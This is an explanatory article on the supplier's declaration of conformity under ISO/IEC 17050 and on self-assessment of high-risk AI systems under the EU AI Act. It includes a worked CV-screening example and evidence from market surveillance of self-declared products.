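# The supplier's declaration of conformity (ISO/IEC 17050) and self-assessment of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

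## What a supplier's declaration of conformity is

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a statement, signed by the party responsible for a product, that the product meets stated requirements, which may come from a technical standard, a purchase contract or a law. Manufacturers issue such declarations for radio equipment, machinery, low-risk medical devices and many other products. The European Union's AI Act uses the same approach for artificial intelligence. In most cases, the provider of a stand-alone high-risk AI system checks the system itself, without an outside body, and signs an "EU declaration of conformity". An international standard, ISO/IEC 17050, specifies what a declaration must contain and the documentation needed to support it.

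### Three parties, three kinds of attestation

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or examination. It usually applies to a product, but it can also apply to a process, a management system, a person or an organisation. *The Conformity Assessment Toolbox*, a handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), divides the work into stages. For an electric kettle, somebody first selects the safety standard that applies and picks sample kettles. In the next stage, determination, an engineer boils the samples dry, measures the leakage current and checks the wiring against the drawings. A reviewer then compares the results with the standard. If the results are satisfactory, somebody issues a statement that the kettle meets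 the requirements, which is called attestation. Where buyers or authorities want continuing assurance, surveillance follows, with fresh checks at the factory, in shops or in homes.

The kettle's manufacturer is the first party because it provides the product. A hotel chain that orders five thousand kettles is the second party because it has a user's interest in them, and it may well send its own inspector. A third party, such as a commercial certification body, is independent of both. Any of the three can attest to conformity, and a supplier's declaration is a first-party attestation. The type of attestation depends on who signs the statement, so it is still first-party if the manufacturer pays an outside laboratory to do every test and then signs the statement itself.

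### Part 1, clause by clause

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly produced *Conformity assessment* (2004), the first of the standard's two parts. A specimen form with guidance takes up two of its six pages. The opening clauses define the vocabulary and set the scope, which covers any sector and any object of assessment. In a note on vocabulary, ISO/IEC rejects a popular synonym for the supplier's declaration: "the term 'self-certification' is deprecated and should not be used". The stated reason is that the term could be confused with attestation by certification bodies, which are third parties. The document that this standard replaced, ISO/IEC's *General criteria for supplier's declaration of conformity* (1996), had a corresponding note.

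Under Clause 4, the declaration is meant to assure the reader that the object conforms and to make clear who is responsible for that conformity and for the declaration. A supplier may use the declaration alone or with another assessment procedure. The supplier may also cite a third party's results, but this does not reduce its own responsibility.

Clause 5 requires the issuer to base the declaration on results of "an appropriate type of conformity assessment activity", carried out by one or more first, second or third parties. A manufacturer can therefore rely entirely on its own bench tests, but signing without any assessment breaches the standard. ISO/IEC 17050 does not define "appropriate". The kettle safety standard or a regulator may specify how many kettles to test and how rigorously; otherwise, the supplier decides. Whatever the sample, the declaration must hold for every unit of the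 type and, for deliveries over a period, for each unit as delivered.

The clause ends by recommending, as good practice, that "the person reviewing the conformity assessment results be different from the signatory". This is advice, since the binding duties in the text all use the word "shall". It separates only the reviewer from the signatory. Under Part 1, the engineer who tested the kettle may review her own results, and a supplier can follow the recommendation by having somebody else sign. ISO and UNIDO want neither the reviewer nor the person who attests to have taken part in the testing, though they would relax this where the risk is low. They also want the reviewer to be a colleague from the same department for lower risks, somebody from another department for medium risks, and an independent organisation for higher risks.

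Clause 6 sets the minimum contents of the document:

- an identification unique to this declaration
- the issuer's name and contact address
- an identification of the object (for a mass-produced kettle, the model number will do)
- the statement of conformity
- a complete and clear list of the standards or other requirements, with any options the supplier selected
- the date and place of issue
- the signature, name and function of the authorised person
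- any limit on the declaration's validity

None of these items is evidence. The supplier may also name a laboratory, date a test report or refer to supporting files, but doesn't have to, and any such references must not mislead the reader. A buyer can therefore have a fully compliant declaration and still not know who tested the kettle or how.

Under the next three clauses, the declaration can be on paper or electronic, and a copy may appear in a catalogue, an invoice or a user manual, or on a website. If the supplier marks the product to show that a declaration exists, people should not be able to mistake the mark for a certification mark and must be able to trace it to the declaration.

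Clause 10 requires the issuer to have procedures for keeping later units in conformity and for re-evaluating the declaration when any of four things happens: a change that significantly affects the design or specification, a change in the standards the declaration cites, a relevant change in the supplier's ownership or management, or information that the object may no longer conform. ISO/IEC sets no interval for routine re-evaluation, so re-evaluation depends on the supplier noticing one of these events. This is rarely hard for a kettle maker, but a maker of software that changes every two weeks has to decide each time whether the change was significant.

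### The file behind the declaration

The second part of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004) covers supporting documentation and is even shorter, with two pages of requirements. A supplier can follow Part 1 without it, but Part 1 refers to it for cases where supporting documentation is "desirable, or necessary". ISO/IEC argues that markets and regulators will more readily accept a declaration if the supporting evidence exists and they can ask for it.

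A supplier that adopts Part 2 must develop and maintain the file so that a reader can trace a path from the declaration to the evidence. It must make the file available to the relevant regulatory authority on request, as far as regulation requires, and may choose whether to show it to anyone else. It must keep the file for as long as the applicable law requires, taking customers' needs into account, and there is no default number of years. The French edition, ISO/IEC's *Évaluation de la conformité* (2004), requires the file to include, where applicable, a description of the object, the design documents, the results of the assessment, and the identity, qualifications and accreditation status of whoever carried it out. (Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent.) If the supplier needs more to demonstrate conformity, it should add a description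 of its management system and other material, such as a risk analysis or a timetable for re-evaluation. It must also record any change to the file that affects the declaration's validity.

In the entry on results, the supplier has to describe the methods, explain why it chose them, and evaluate the results, including deviations and waivers. An authority could use this information to find out whether the assessment was "appropriate" in the sense of Part 1. A customer has no right to the information under the standard and must negotiate access to it.

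### Reports, certificates and marks

People often confuse the declaration with test reports and certificates, which also accompany products. A test report comes earlier in the process and goes to the person who will review the results and attest conformity. It records which samples a laboratory examined, the methods it used and the results, in enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work. A certificate is a third party's statement of conformity. ISO and UNIDO use "certificate" only for third-party statements, but they use "declaration" for a purchaser's statement as well as a supplier's. ISO/IEC 17050 uses "declaration" more narrowly, for first-party statements only.

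A mark is a sign on the product, and its meaning depends on who controls it. It may be the maker's own trade mark, a certification body's mark that the maker uses under licence, or one that legislation requires, like the EU's CE marking. ISO and UNIDO warn that a company with a certified quality management system must not put the certifier's mark on its products, because the certifier never assessed the products. Similarly, if a certifier has tested one early sample of a kettle, the maker might say that its kettles follow a certified design, but it should not call the kettles themselves certified.

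### From Guide 22 to the present text

ISO and IEC first published criteria for supplier's declarations in 1982, as ISO/IEC Guide 22, and revised them in 1996. The 1996 edition already contained much of today's text, including the rule that a declaration must be based on testing or assessment by a first, second or third party. But it covered only products, processes and services, and it listed six minimum contents for a declaration, where the present standard lists eight. The 2004 revision mostly added material on what happens before and after the declaration is signed, including a clause on re-evaluation, advice about the reviewer and the signatory, and a companion document on supporting files.

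In Europe, the new standard replaced EN 45014, which dated from 1998. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged in autumn 2004, and their national members had until April 2005 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

The text has hardly changed since. According to the catalogue, ISO/IEC began its latest periodic reviews of Parts 1 and 2 on 25 September 2025. It confirmed Part 1 without revision on 30 October 2025 and confirmed Part 2 on 12 February 2026. Confirmation is modest evidence that a standard is still adequate. The Japanese Standards Association briefing *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026) describes a debate over such reviews in CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for conformity assessment. Some members thought voters needed background information on each standard so that they would not confirm old texts out of habit, while others feared that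 such information would steer the vote. In April 2026, a large majority agreed to keep supplying it, limited to objective facts.

### When a supplier's own statement is enough

Neither part of the standard specifies when a regulator or buyer should accept a declaration and when they should require third-party assessment. ISO and UNIDO don't provide a checklist either, but their advice on designing assessment schemes suggests several relevant conditions.

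Whoever sets up a scheme should first ask how likely a product is to fall short of its requirements and what the consequences would be, such as lost sales or injury. When the risk is high, an independent body usually at least reviews the evidence and issues the attestation. When the risk is lower, the body's fees and the wait for a certificate may outweigh the harm that its review prevents.

The requirements must also be clear. ISO and UNIDO want standards that a manufacturer, a purchaser and an independent body can all apply, with limiting values, tolerances and test methods that give repeatable results. They tell drafters to avoid phrases such as "of adequate strength". A maximum leakage current for a kettle is clear in this sense. If the standard instead required the kettle to be adequately safe, the maker's engineer and an inspector could disagree in good faith, and the declaration would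 convey little beyond the maker's opinion. A vague requirement also causes trouble for a certifier, but the certifier is not selling the kettle.

If no one outside the company checks a product before it goes on sale, someone has to check it afterwards. ISO and UNIDO list post-market surveillance and sanctions for nonconformity among the common features of technical regulation, but not specifically as conditions for self-declaration. It is reasonable to infer that self-declaration depends on them, because without checks and penalties a company would face no consequences for a careless declaration. ISO and UNIDO add that economic constraints usually lead authorities to focus on the highest-risk products and those that have drawn complaints, which leaves ordinary goods with little scrutiny.

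ISO and UNIDO observe in their handbook that third-party assessment has become a practical necessity in many developing countries, often because they lack strict product liability laws. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can prove negligence. Buyers without that protection have less reason to trust a supplier's own declaration, so they will want a third party's assessment as well.

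Trade bodies focus on the cost of repeat testing, because an exporter may have to pay to have the same kettle retested for every market. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to let conformity assessment procedures obstruct trade unnecessarily. The committee that oversees the agreement has adopted recommendations on these procedures, which WTO (2014) reprints with an indicative list of ways to get countries to accept one another's results. The OECD's *Technical Barriers to Trade* reports that EU imports from other OECD countries, and trade within the EU, grew for radio and telecommunications equipment and for low-risk medical devices eligible for a supplier's declaration. The results for machinery were ambiguous. The most striking growth was in exports from developing countries outside the OECD, which rose in all three sectors.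 The size of the effect seemed to depend on which procedure the declaration had replaced. These results concern the volume of trade and don't show whether the goods were safe.

### FactSheets and the first step towards AI

Researchers at IBM were the first to propose applying the supplier's declaration to AI. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each AI service come with a document modelled on the declaration. An AI service is a function, such as speech transcription, that a customer's software calls over the internet. Developers who buy such a service tend to know far less about machine learning than the people who built it.

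The supplier would fill in the document under five headings: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. Safety covered fairness, explainability and the service's behaviour when real data drift away from the training data. Lineage meant a record of datasets, model versions and retraining. The sample questions cover the intended use of the output, the datasets on which the supplier tested the service and the results, any possible bias or other safety risks the supplier knows of, and whether anyone checked robustness against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool the model. A supplier could keep the details of its algorithm secret for competitive reasons but should still name the general class of algorithm. It could add test results later but never delete any, and each change to the service would require a new version of the document. The worked examples were two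 invented services, one for fingerprint verification and one for trending topics.

A FactSheet, though, lacks the central element of an ISO/IEC 17050 declaration, a statement of conformity with listed requirements. In 2018 there were few requirements to list. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that there was no standard choice of performance measure, no standard way of estimating it, and no standard test for drifting data. They wanted common measures and test conditions, because suppliers could otherwise choose whatever made their service look good, and they hoped that precise specifications would make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary. Until such specifications existed, a FactSheet could only disclose what the supplier had done and leave the judgement to the reader.

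The FactSheets paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first. It argued that customers would come to expect them, much as appliance buyers expect an Energy Star label, and that compulsory outside checks on immature requirements might stifle a young industry. Third-party certification could follow, probably only for the highest-stakes uses, regulated business processes and the public sector. The paper gives children's toys as an example of a product for which a supplier's declaration is not enough. In the United States, manufacturers can self-report compliance for many consumer products, but an accepted laboratory has to test those made for children.

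FactSheets did not become the general practice their inventors intended. IBM built them into its software for managing AI models, but developers more widely adopted the model card, a related format that another group of researchers proposed soon after the IBM paper first appeared. A model card describes a single trained model, whereas a FactSheet describes a whole service.

ISO and IEC are still drafting common rules for assessing AI systems. ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance to those who develop and operate conformity assessment schemes for AI, including certification schemes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024) was a fifth working draft. ISO/IEC opened a ballot on a committee draft in November 2025 and released a further draft for public comment in August 2026, with a German deadline of 3 November 2026. ISO's website lists the document as a draft in the enquiry phase. According to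 JSA, the drafters want schemes that can combine product certification with other forms, such as certification of the supplier's management system, because AI systems keep learning and changing. They are building on a revision of ISO/IEC 17067, which until now has covered only product certification. The draft of that revision, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), covers schemes of every kind and has an annex on those that include a declaration. Two companion standards are already in force, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that audit them. A supplier can declare conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 today, but the declaration would cover how the company runs its AI work, not any particular system it sells.

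## How the EU AI Act uses self-assessment and self-declaration

ISO/IEC 17050 provides the concept behind self-declaration under the AI Act, but not its legal basis. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2024), does not cite the standard, and following it gives a provider no legal advantage. Providers gain a presumption of conformity only by following harmonised standards or common specifications. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. The Commission can adopt common specifications itself when suitable standards are missing.

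The Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022), says manufacturers may use ISO/IEC 17050 as guidance when they draft a declaration, provided the result agrees with the legislation that applies to the product. The introduction to Part 1 of the standard already notes that its requirements may need supplementing for use with regulations.

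### From Module A to Annex VI

The AI Act's procedure is modelled on Module A, "internal production control", from the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). The decision is a template for legislators, with blanks for each new law's requirements and a choice of several assessment procedures, including Module A. Under Module A, the manufacturer compiles a technical file that includes a risk analysis, controls production so that every unit matches the file, affixes the CE marking and signs a declaration "on his sole responsibility". The manufacturer keeps the file and the declaration for ten years. Module A is older than ISO/IEC 17050, as it already appeared in the 1993 decision that the 2008 decision replaced.

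Module A involves no outside body, and a European Commission paper describes it as an option for products of low risk and complexity. The 2008 decision also offers two stricter variants: Module A1, which adds supervised tests on every product, and Module A2, which adds checks on samples at random intervals. For both, the manufacturer chooses either a notified body or an accredited in-house body, which must be independent of the manufacturer's design and production departments. The AI Act has no equivalent of either variant. The provider of a stand-alone system assesses it without an outside body or, for some biometric systems, goes through a full third-party assessment.

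Annex VI of the EU AI Act adapts Module A to software. It replaces control over the production line with a check on the design and development process. The provider must also check its own quality management system, which Module A does not require.

### Who may assess their own system

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, the conformity assessment procedure depends on the kind of high-risk system. Annex III lists eight areas of use, and providers in seven of them (points 2 to 8) must use internal control. These seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers can hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no formal place in the procedure.

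Point 1, biometrics, covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. For these systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If none exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess its quality management system and technical documentation. When the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

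The seven other areas have no such condition. A provider of a CV-screening system may assess it against the text of the Act alone, even if no harmonised standard exists. That text includes requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", the kind of wording that ISO and UNIDO advise drafters to avoid.

EU law is stricter about self-assessment for AI systems in regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which follow the procedure in their own sectoral law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) as amended in 2026, a manufacturer can use that option for a product containing high-risk AI only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Including AI in a product does not by itself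 require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If a system falls under both a sectoral law and Annex III, the sectoral procedure takes precedence.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, has a similar rule. Makers of "important" products, such as password managers, may assess their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise, including where none of these exist, they need a third party. A password manager can therefore need third-party assessment in circumstances where the AI Act does not require it for software that ranks job applicants.

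Under Article 43(6), the Commission may require third-party assessment, or parts of it, for systems in points 2 to 8. It would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

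Before any of these procedures begins, the provider makes an earlier assessment of its own. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The exemption is open to a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
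- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a task that merely prepares for an assessment

A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify under the first of these, but one that scores applicants almost certainly would not. Scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling, and a system in an Annex III area that profiles people is always high-risk.

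Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the documentation on request. It does not need a declaration of conformity or CE marking. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the member states where it offers the system. A rejected job applicant who looks up a CV tool might therefore find the condition "narrow procedural task" with no explanation of why the tool meets it.

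### A CV-screening system, from file to signature

Suppose a company with forty employees sells a system that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and sends a shortlist to a recruiter. This is a high-risk use under point 4 of Annex III. The company licenses the underlying language model from a larger developer.

The company starts with the technical file, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. The file describes the system's intended purpose, its architecture, the origin and labelling of the CVs used in training, human oversight and the security measures. It includes test results for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, with reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. It also covers risk management and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. If the company has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe in detail how it has met the requirements.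 Some of this information belongs to the model's developer, so the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will supply.

With the file in place, the company carries out the three checks in Annex VI of the EU AI Act:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. That means having written procedures for such things as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.
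2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's essential requirements. These concern risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the file. If the file describes a comparison of scores for equally qualified men and women, for instance, the company has to confirm that its developers actually made that comparison.

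None of the three checks requires a new test. In the second, the company reviews documents it wrote itself, and this covers test evidence only because those documents must include it. Article 9 does require providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, but the Act does not set an acceptable difference in scores between men and women. Unless a standard sets one, the company chooses the threshold and then checks itself against it.

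If the result is satisfactory, the company draws up the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. Annex V requires the following items:

- the system's name and type, with any further reference needed to trace it, such as a version number
- the name and address of the company or, where applicable, its authorised representative
- a statement that the company issues the declaration under its sole responsibility
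- a statement that the system conforms with the AI Act and with any other EU law that requires such a declaration
- a statement that the system complies with EU data protection law, because it processes personal data
- references to the harmonised standards or common specifications the company used
- the notified body's details, the procedure it followed and its certificate, where applicable (for this system there are none)
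- the place and date of issue, and the signatory's name, function and signature, with an indication of whom they sign for

If the company has used no harmonised standards or common specifications, it has nothing to enter under the sixth item. The declaration is still complete, but a reader then learns from it only that the company considers the system compliant with the Act.

The company next applies the CE marking. Because it supplies its software online, the marking is digital, and users must be able to reach it easily from the interface. Under Article 49, the company then registers itself and the system in the EU database and uploads a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. The entry for a recruitment system is public, so applicants can read the declaration but not the technical file. The company keeps both documents for ten years after the system first goes on the market.

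The company must assess the system again after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that it did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Extending the system to recommend which employees to promote changes its purpose and so requires a new assessment. Replacing the language model with a newer one may also require one, depending on whether the company planned for the change and whether it affects compliance. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the company determined in advance and described in the file do not count as substantial. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial, much as a supplier decides under ISO/IEC 17050 whether a design change is significant.

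### The declaration beside ISO/IEC 17050

Most of what an ISO/IEC 17050 declaration must contain also appears in Annex V. The larger differences are in the work that supports the declaration and in who can see it.

| | ISO/IEC 17050 | AI Act, internal control |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the declaration | An "appropriate" assessment by any party | Three set checks by the provider |
| Identification | Unique identifier for the declaration, and the object's identity | System's name, type and a traceable reference |
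| Requirements declared | Complete list chosen by supplier, buyer or regulator | The Act, other relevant EU law, and any standards used |
| Reviewer and signatory | Should be different people (advice only) | No rule |
| Supporting file | Needed if the supplier adopts Part 2 | Always compulsory |
| Retention | As the applicable law requires | Ten years |
| Publication | Optional | In the EU database for most Annex III systems |
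| Reassessment | After any of four kinds of event | After a substantial modification |

The voluntary standard goes further than the law in separating the reviewer from the signatory. One engineer at the CV-screening company could write the technical file, perform all three checks and sign the declaration without breaching Annex V or Annex VI. The EU railway agency's glossary entry *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)* (ERA), which is based on the Blue Guide, adds only that the signatory must work for the manufacturer or its authorised representative. It sets no minimum level of seniority.

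### What the signature does in law

A provider that draws up the declaration assumes responsibility for the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. The AI Act takes this rule almost word for word from the European Union's 2008 decision. Signing the declaration does not create a presumption that the system complies, so an authority that doubts the declaration can check whether it does. But signing makes it hard for the provider to argue later that a component supplier or an outside laboratory was responsible.

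A provider that breaches its obligations, which include carrying out the assessment and drawing up the declaration, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and under the 2026 amendments also for small mid-caps, the next size up, the limit is whichever is lower. If the CV-screening company has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine is €180,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The Act sets no separate maximum for a false declaration.

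A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's technical documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. If the declaration of conformity is missing or incorrect, the authority can order the provider to fix the problem and, if it persists, restrict or withdraw the system. The authority does not first have to show that the system harmed anybody.

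National authorities will supervise the CV-screening company because another firm developed its language model. If the same corporate group had built both the model and the system, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would supervise it instead. The EU's 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the company's documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. Employers and job applicants have no comparable right to the documents, but they can complain to the authority.

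### The law after the 2026 amendments

Providers of Annex III systems do not yet have to meet these obligations. The amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the providers' duties. Articles 43 and 47 to 49 are in Section 5 and have formally applied since August 2026, but they have no high-risk systems to govern until the classification rules take effect.

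The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was sold before that date. A company that starts selling its CV-screening system in November 2027 and doesn't change the design may never have to sign a declaration for it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

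Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees, may submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission must produce. Small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality management system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Every firm's quality management must be proportionate to its size, but the required level of protection is the same for all. The Commission's design of the form will determine how much detail authorities can check.

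Late standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. CEN and CENELEC opened a public enquiry on the first major draft, prEN 18286 on quality management systems, in October 2025. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, which requires a finished standard and a citation in the Official Journal. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council still described standards, common specifications and alternative guidance as delayed. If these are still unavailable in December 2027, the CV-screening company can assess its own system without them, but a provider of emotion-recognition software will need a notified body.

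Notified bodies were also behind schedule. The same recitals cite delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. The amendments therefore let bodies already designated under sectoral product laws assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, on certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 18-month period ends about six months before the product obligations begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. It does not help with stand-alone biometric systems, which need bodies designated under the AI Act. To speed up designation, the amendments allow a single application where a sectoral law provides for one, and they add a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess.

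## How self-declaration has worked in practice

European manufacturers have long declared the conformity of their own electrical goods under Module A, the procedure that the AI Act adapts. Most evidence on self-declaration therefore comes from lamps, chargers and toasters, which a laboratory can test against a precise standard. The evidence on AI is much more limited, consisting of a research trial with a single system and the record of a New York City law that lets employers judge whether it covers them.

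### Electrical goods on European shelves

In 2022, members of the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, bought 120 CE-marked products from shops in seven EU countries. The products were lamps, battery chargers, hair dryers, heaters, irons and similar goods that the manufacturer or importer had declared compliant without third-party assessment. According to Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), 85 of the 120 (71%) failed, and 28 (23%) had faults that could injure someone or damage property. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that the laboratory had no ties to the association and applied only the safety clauses of the harmonised standards, so the figures exclude purely formal faults.

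The association's members sell third-party certification, and the results help them sell it. Intertek and Nemko are both in that business, and an Intertek manager bought 20 of the samples himself. More seriously, the survey included no certified products, so it can't show whether those would have done better. The share of dangerous products rose from 17% in an earlier survey to 23%, but with 120 products the difference could be due to chance. Intertek dates the earlier survey to 2017, whereas BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* implies that it took place in 2012.

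Public authorities, which don't sell certification, have found failure rates at least as high. In a campaign that began in 2006, authorities from 15 member states examined 226 portable lamps. Of these, 162 (72%) failed at least one technical requirement and 74 (33%) had serious hazards. In a second campaign, 20 member states tested 210 extension leads. Only one in six complied fully, and the authorities considered about 58% dangerous enough to justify a sales ban or recall.

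These rates don't apply to electrical goods in general. The authorities picked lamps partly because they already had many reports of unsafe ones, and they warned in their report that the results were not a reliable estimate even for lamps. Results elsewhere vary widely by product. Swissinfo's *More than one in four electrical appliances fail Swiss safety checks* gives a much lower failure rate than the 80% that Hungary's consumer protection authority, NATCP, found when it tested USB chargers.

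Some suppliers apparently skip the procedure. In the lamp campaign, 53 products had administrative faults such as a missing declaration or a missing or incorrect technical file. Interim results from JAHARP2020, a later joint campaign by European authorities, show administrative faults in 98 of 200 internet-connected devices, including missing declarations and technical documentation. A product without a technical file may have been tested, but the inspector has no evidence of it.

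### Why OSHA refused suppliers' declarations

In the United States, by contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent laboratories to certify most electrical equipment for workplaces before sale. The laboratories also inspect the factories, typically two to four times a year. In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for low-risk electrical products instead. It argued that compulsory certification was a barrier to trade and that Europeans were at least as safe from electrical accidents as Americans. OSHA invited comments, received 74, and refused the request in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (OSHA, 2010).

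OSHA refused largely because US law required substantial evidence that the new system would give workers a high degree of protection. Commenters agreed that neither the United States nor Europe had data that could separate the safety records of certified and uncertified equipment. OSHA's rough comparison for 2005 gave 0.46 equipment-related electrical injuries per 100,000 workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU. OSHA acknowledged that the two sets of statistics used different categories and methods, and that neither counted injuries from nonconforming products separately. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which system is safer, and OSHA said it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe's purposes.

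The Commission's evidence was also weak. It claimed that only one electrical product had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years, and that this was a steam iron that a third party had tested but that had changed during production. OSHA objected that the Commission had not said which records it searched.

A dispute over the American certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL) came closer to the central question of whether outside testing catches faults that a manufacturer would miss. UL reported that 14% to 45% of products failed its initial tests, depending on the type of product. It estimated that at least 20% of the products it received would have gone on sale with faults without its review. The Commission replied that manufacturers submit prototypes to find such faults, and that under self-declaration they would run the same tests and correct the same designs. OSHA answered that the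 Commission had no data to support this. UL's figures don't settle the question either, because they don't measure how many of the faults manufacturers would have found themselves.

OSHA's other objections depended less on statistics. It argued that under self-declaration, authorities find bad products only after they reach the market, nobody checks beforehand that the manufacturer is competent to test them, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in a pass. Some commenters pointed out that US regulators accept manufacturers' own declarations for cars. OSHA replied that a few large, well-known companies dominate the car industry and that recalls cost them a great deal, whereas a maker of electrical goods may be small, foreign and hard to trace. Commenters also cited workers' protective equipment. OSHA replied that a user or inspector can generally confirm that such equipment complies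 by looking at it, but can't check the inside of an electrical appliance that way.

OSHA also estimated that it would need about $360 million a year to run a self-declaration system, because it would have to check products on the market itself. Its laboratory programme cost about $1 million a year, and its entire budget was about $558 million. The $1 million leaves out the fees that manufacturers pay to the laboratories, so the comparison understates the cost of certification. Still, most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors enforcing the law for these products. Either OSHA's estimate was far too high or European countries were running self-declaration with much less surveillance than OSHA thought necessary.

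### What outside assessors miss

Gas appliances provide a partial test of the case for certification, because EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of any model produced in series. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that authorities tested 74 barbecues, camping cookers and gas stoves, and 54 (73%) failed. Of these, 23 failed on documents or markings and 31 on performance, such as safety at high temperature. The authorities rated most of the failures as low risk, but some assessments were unfinished. The failure rate is similar to the one the TIC Council found for self-declared goods, although the tests were different. The Commission doesn't say how many of the failed products had been through the required examination, so some makers may have evaded it.

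UL Solutions, a certifier, bought 145 seasonal lighting products in the United States for its *2025 UL 588 Market Survey*. It reports that the products it had certified complied more often than those certified by other recognised laboratories. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is right, a certificate's value depends on which laboratory issued it.

The best-known European failure of outside assessment involved the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality system, examined its design file and carried out periodic audits. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but did not inspect its business records or have the implants themselves tested. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. French inspectors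 discovered this in 2010. By then, surgeons around the world had used the company's implants in hundreds of thousands of women.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15, 2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. However, a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

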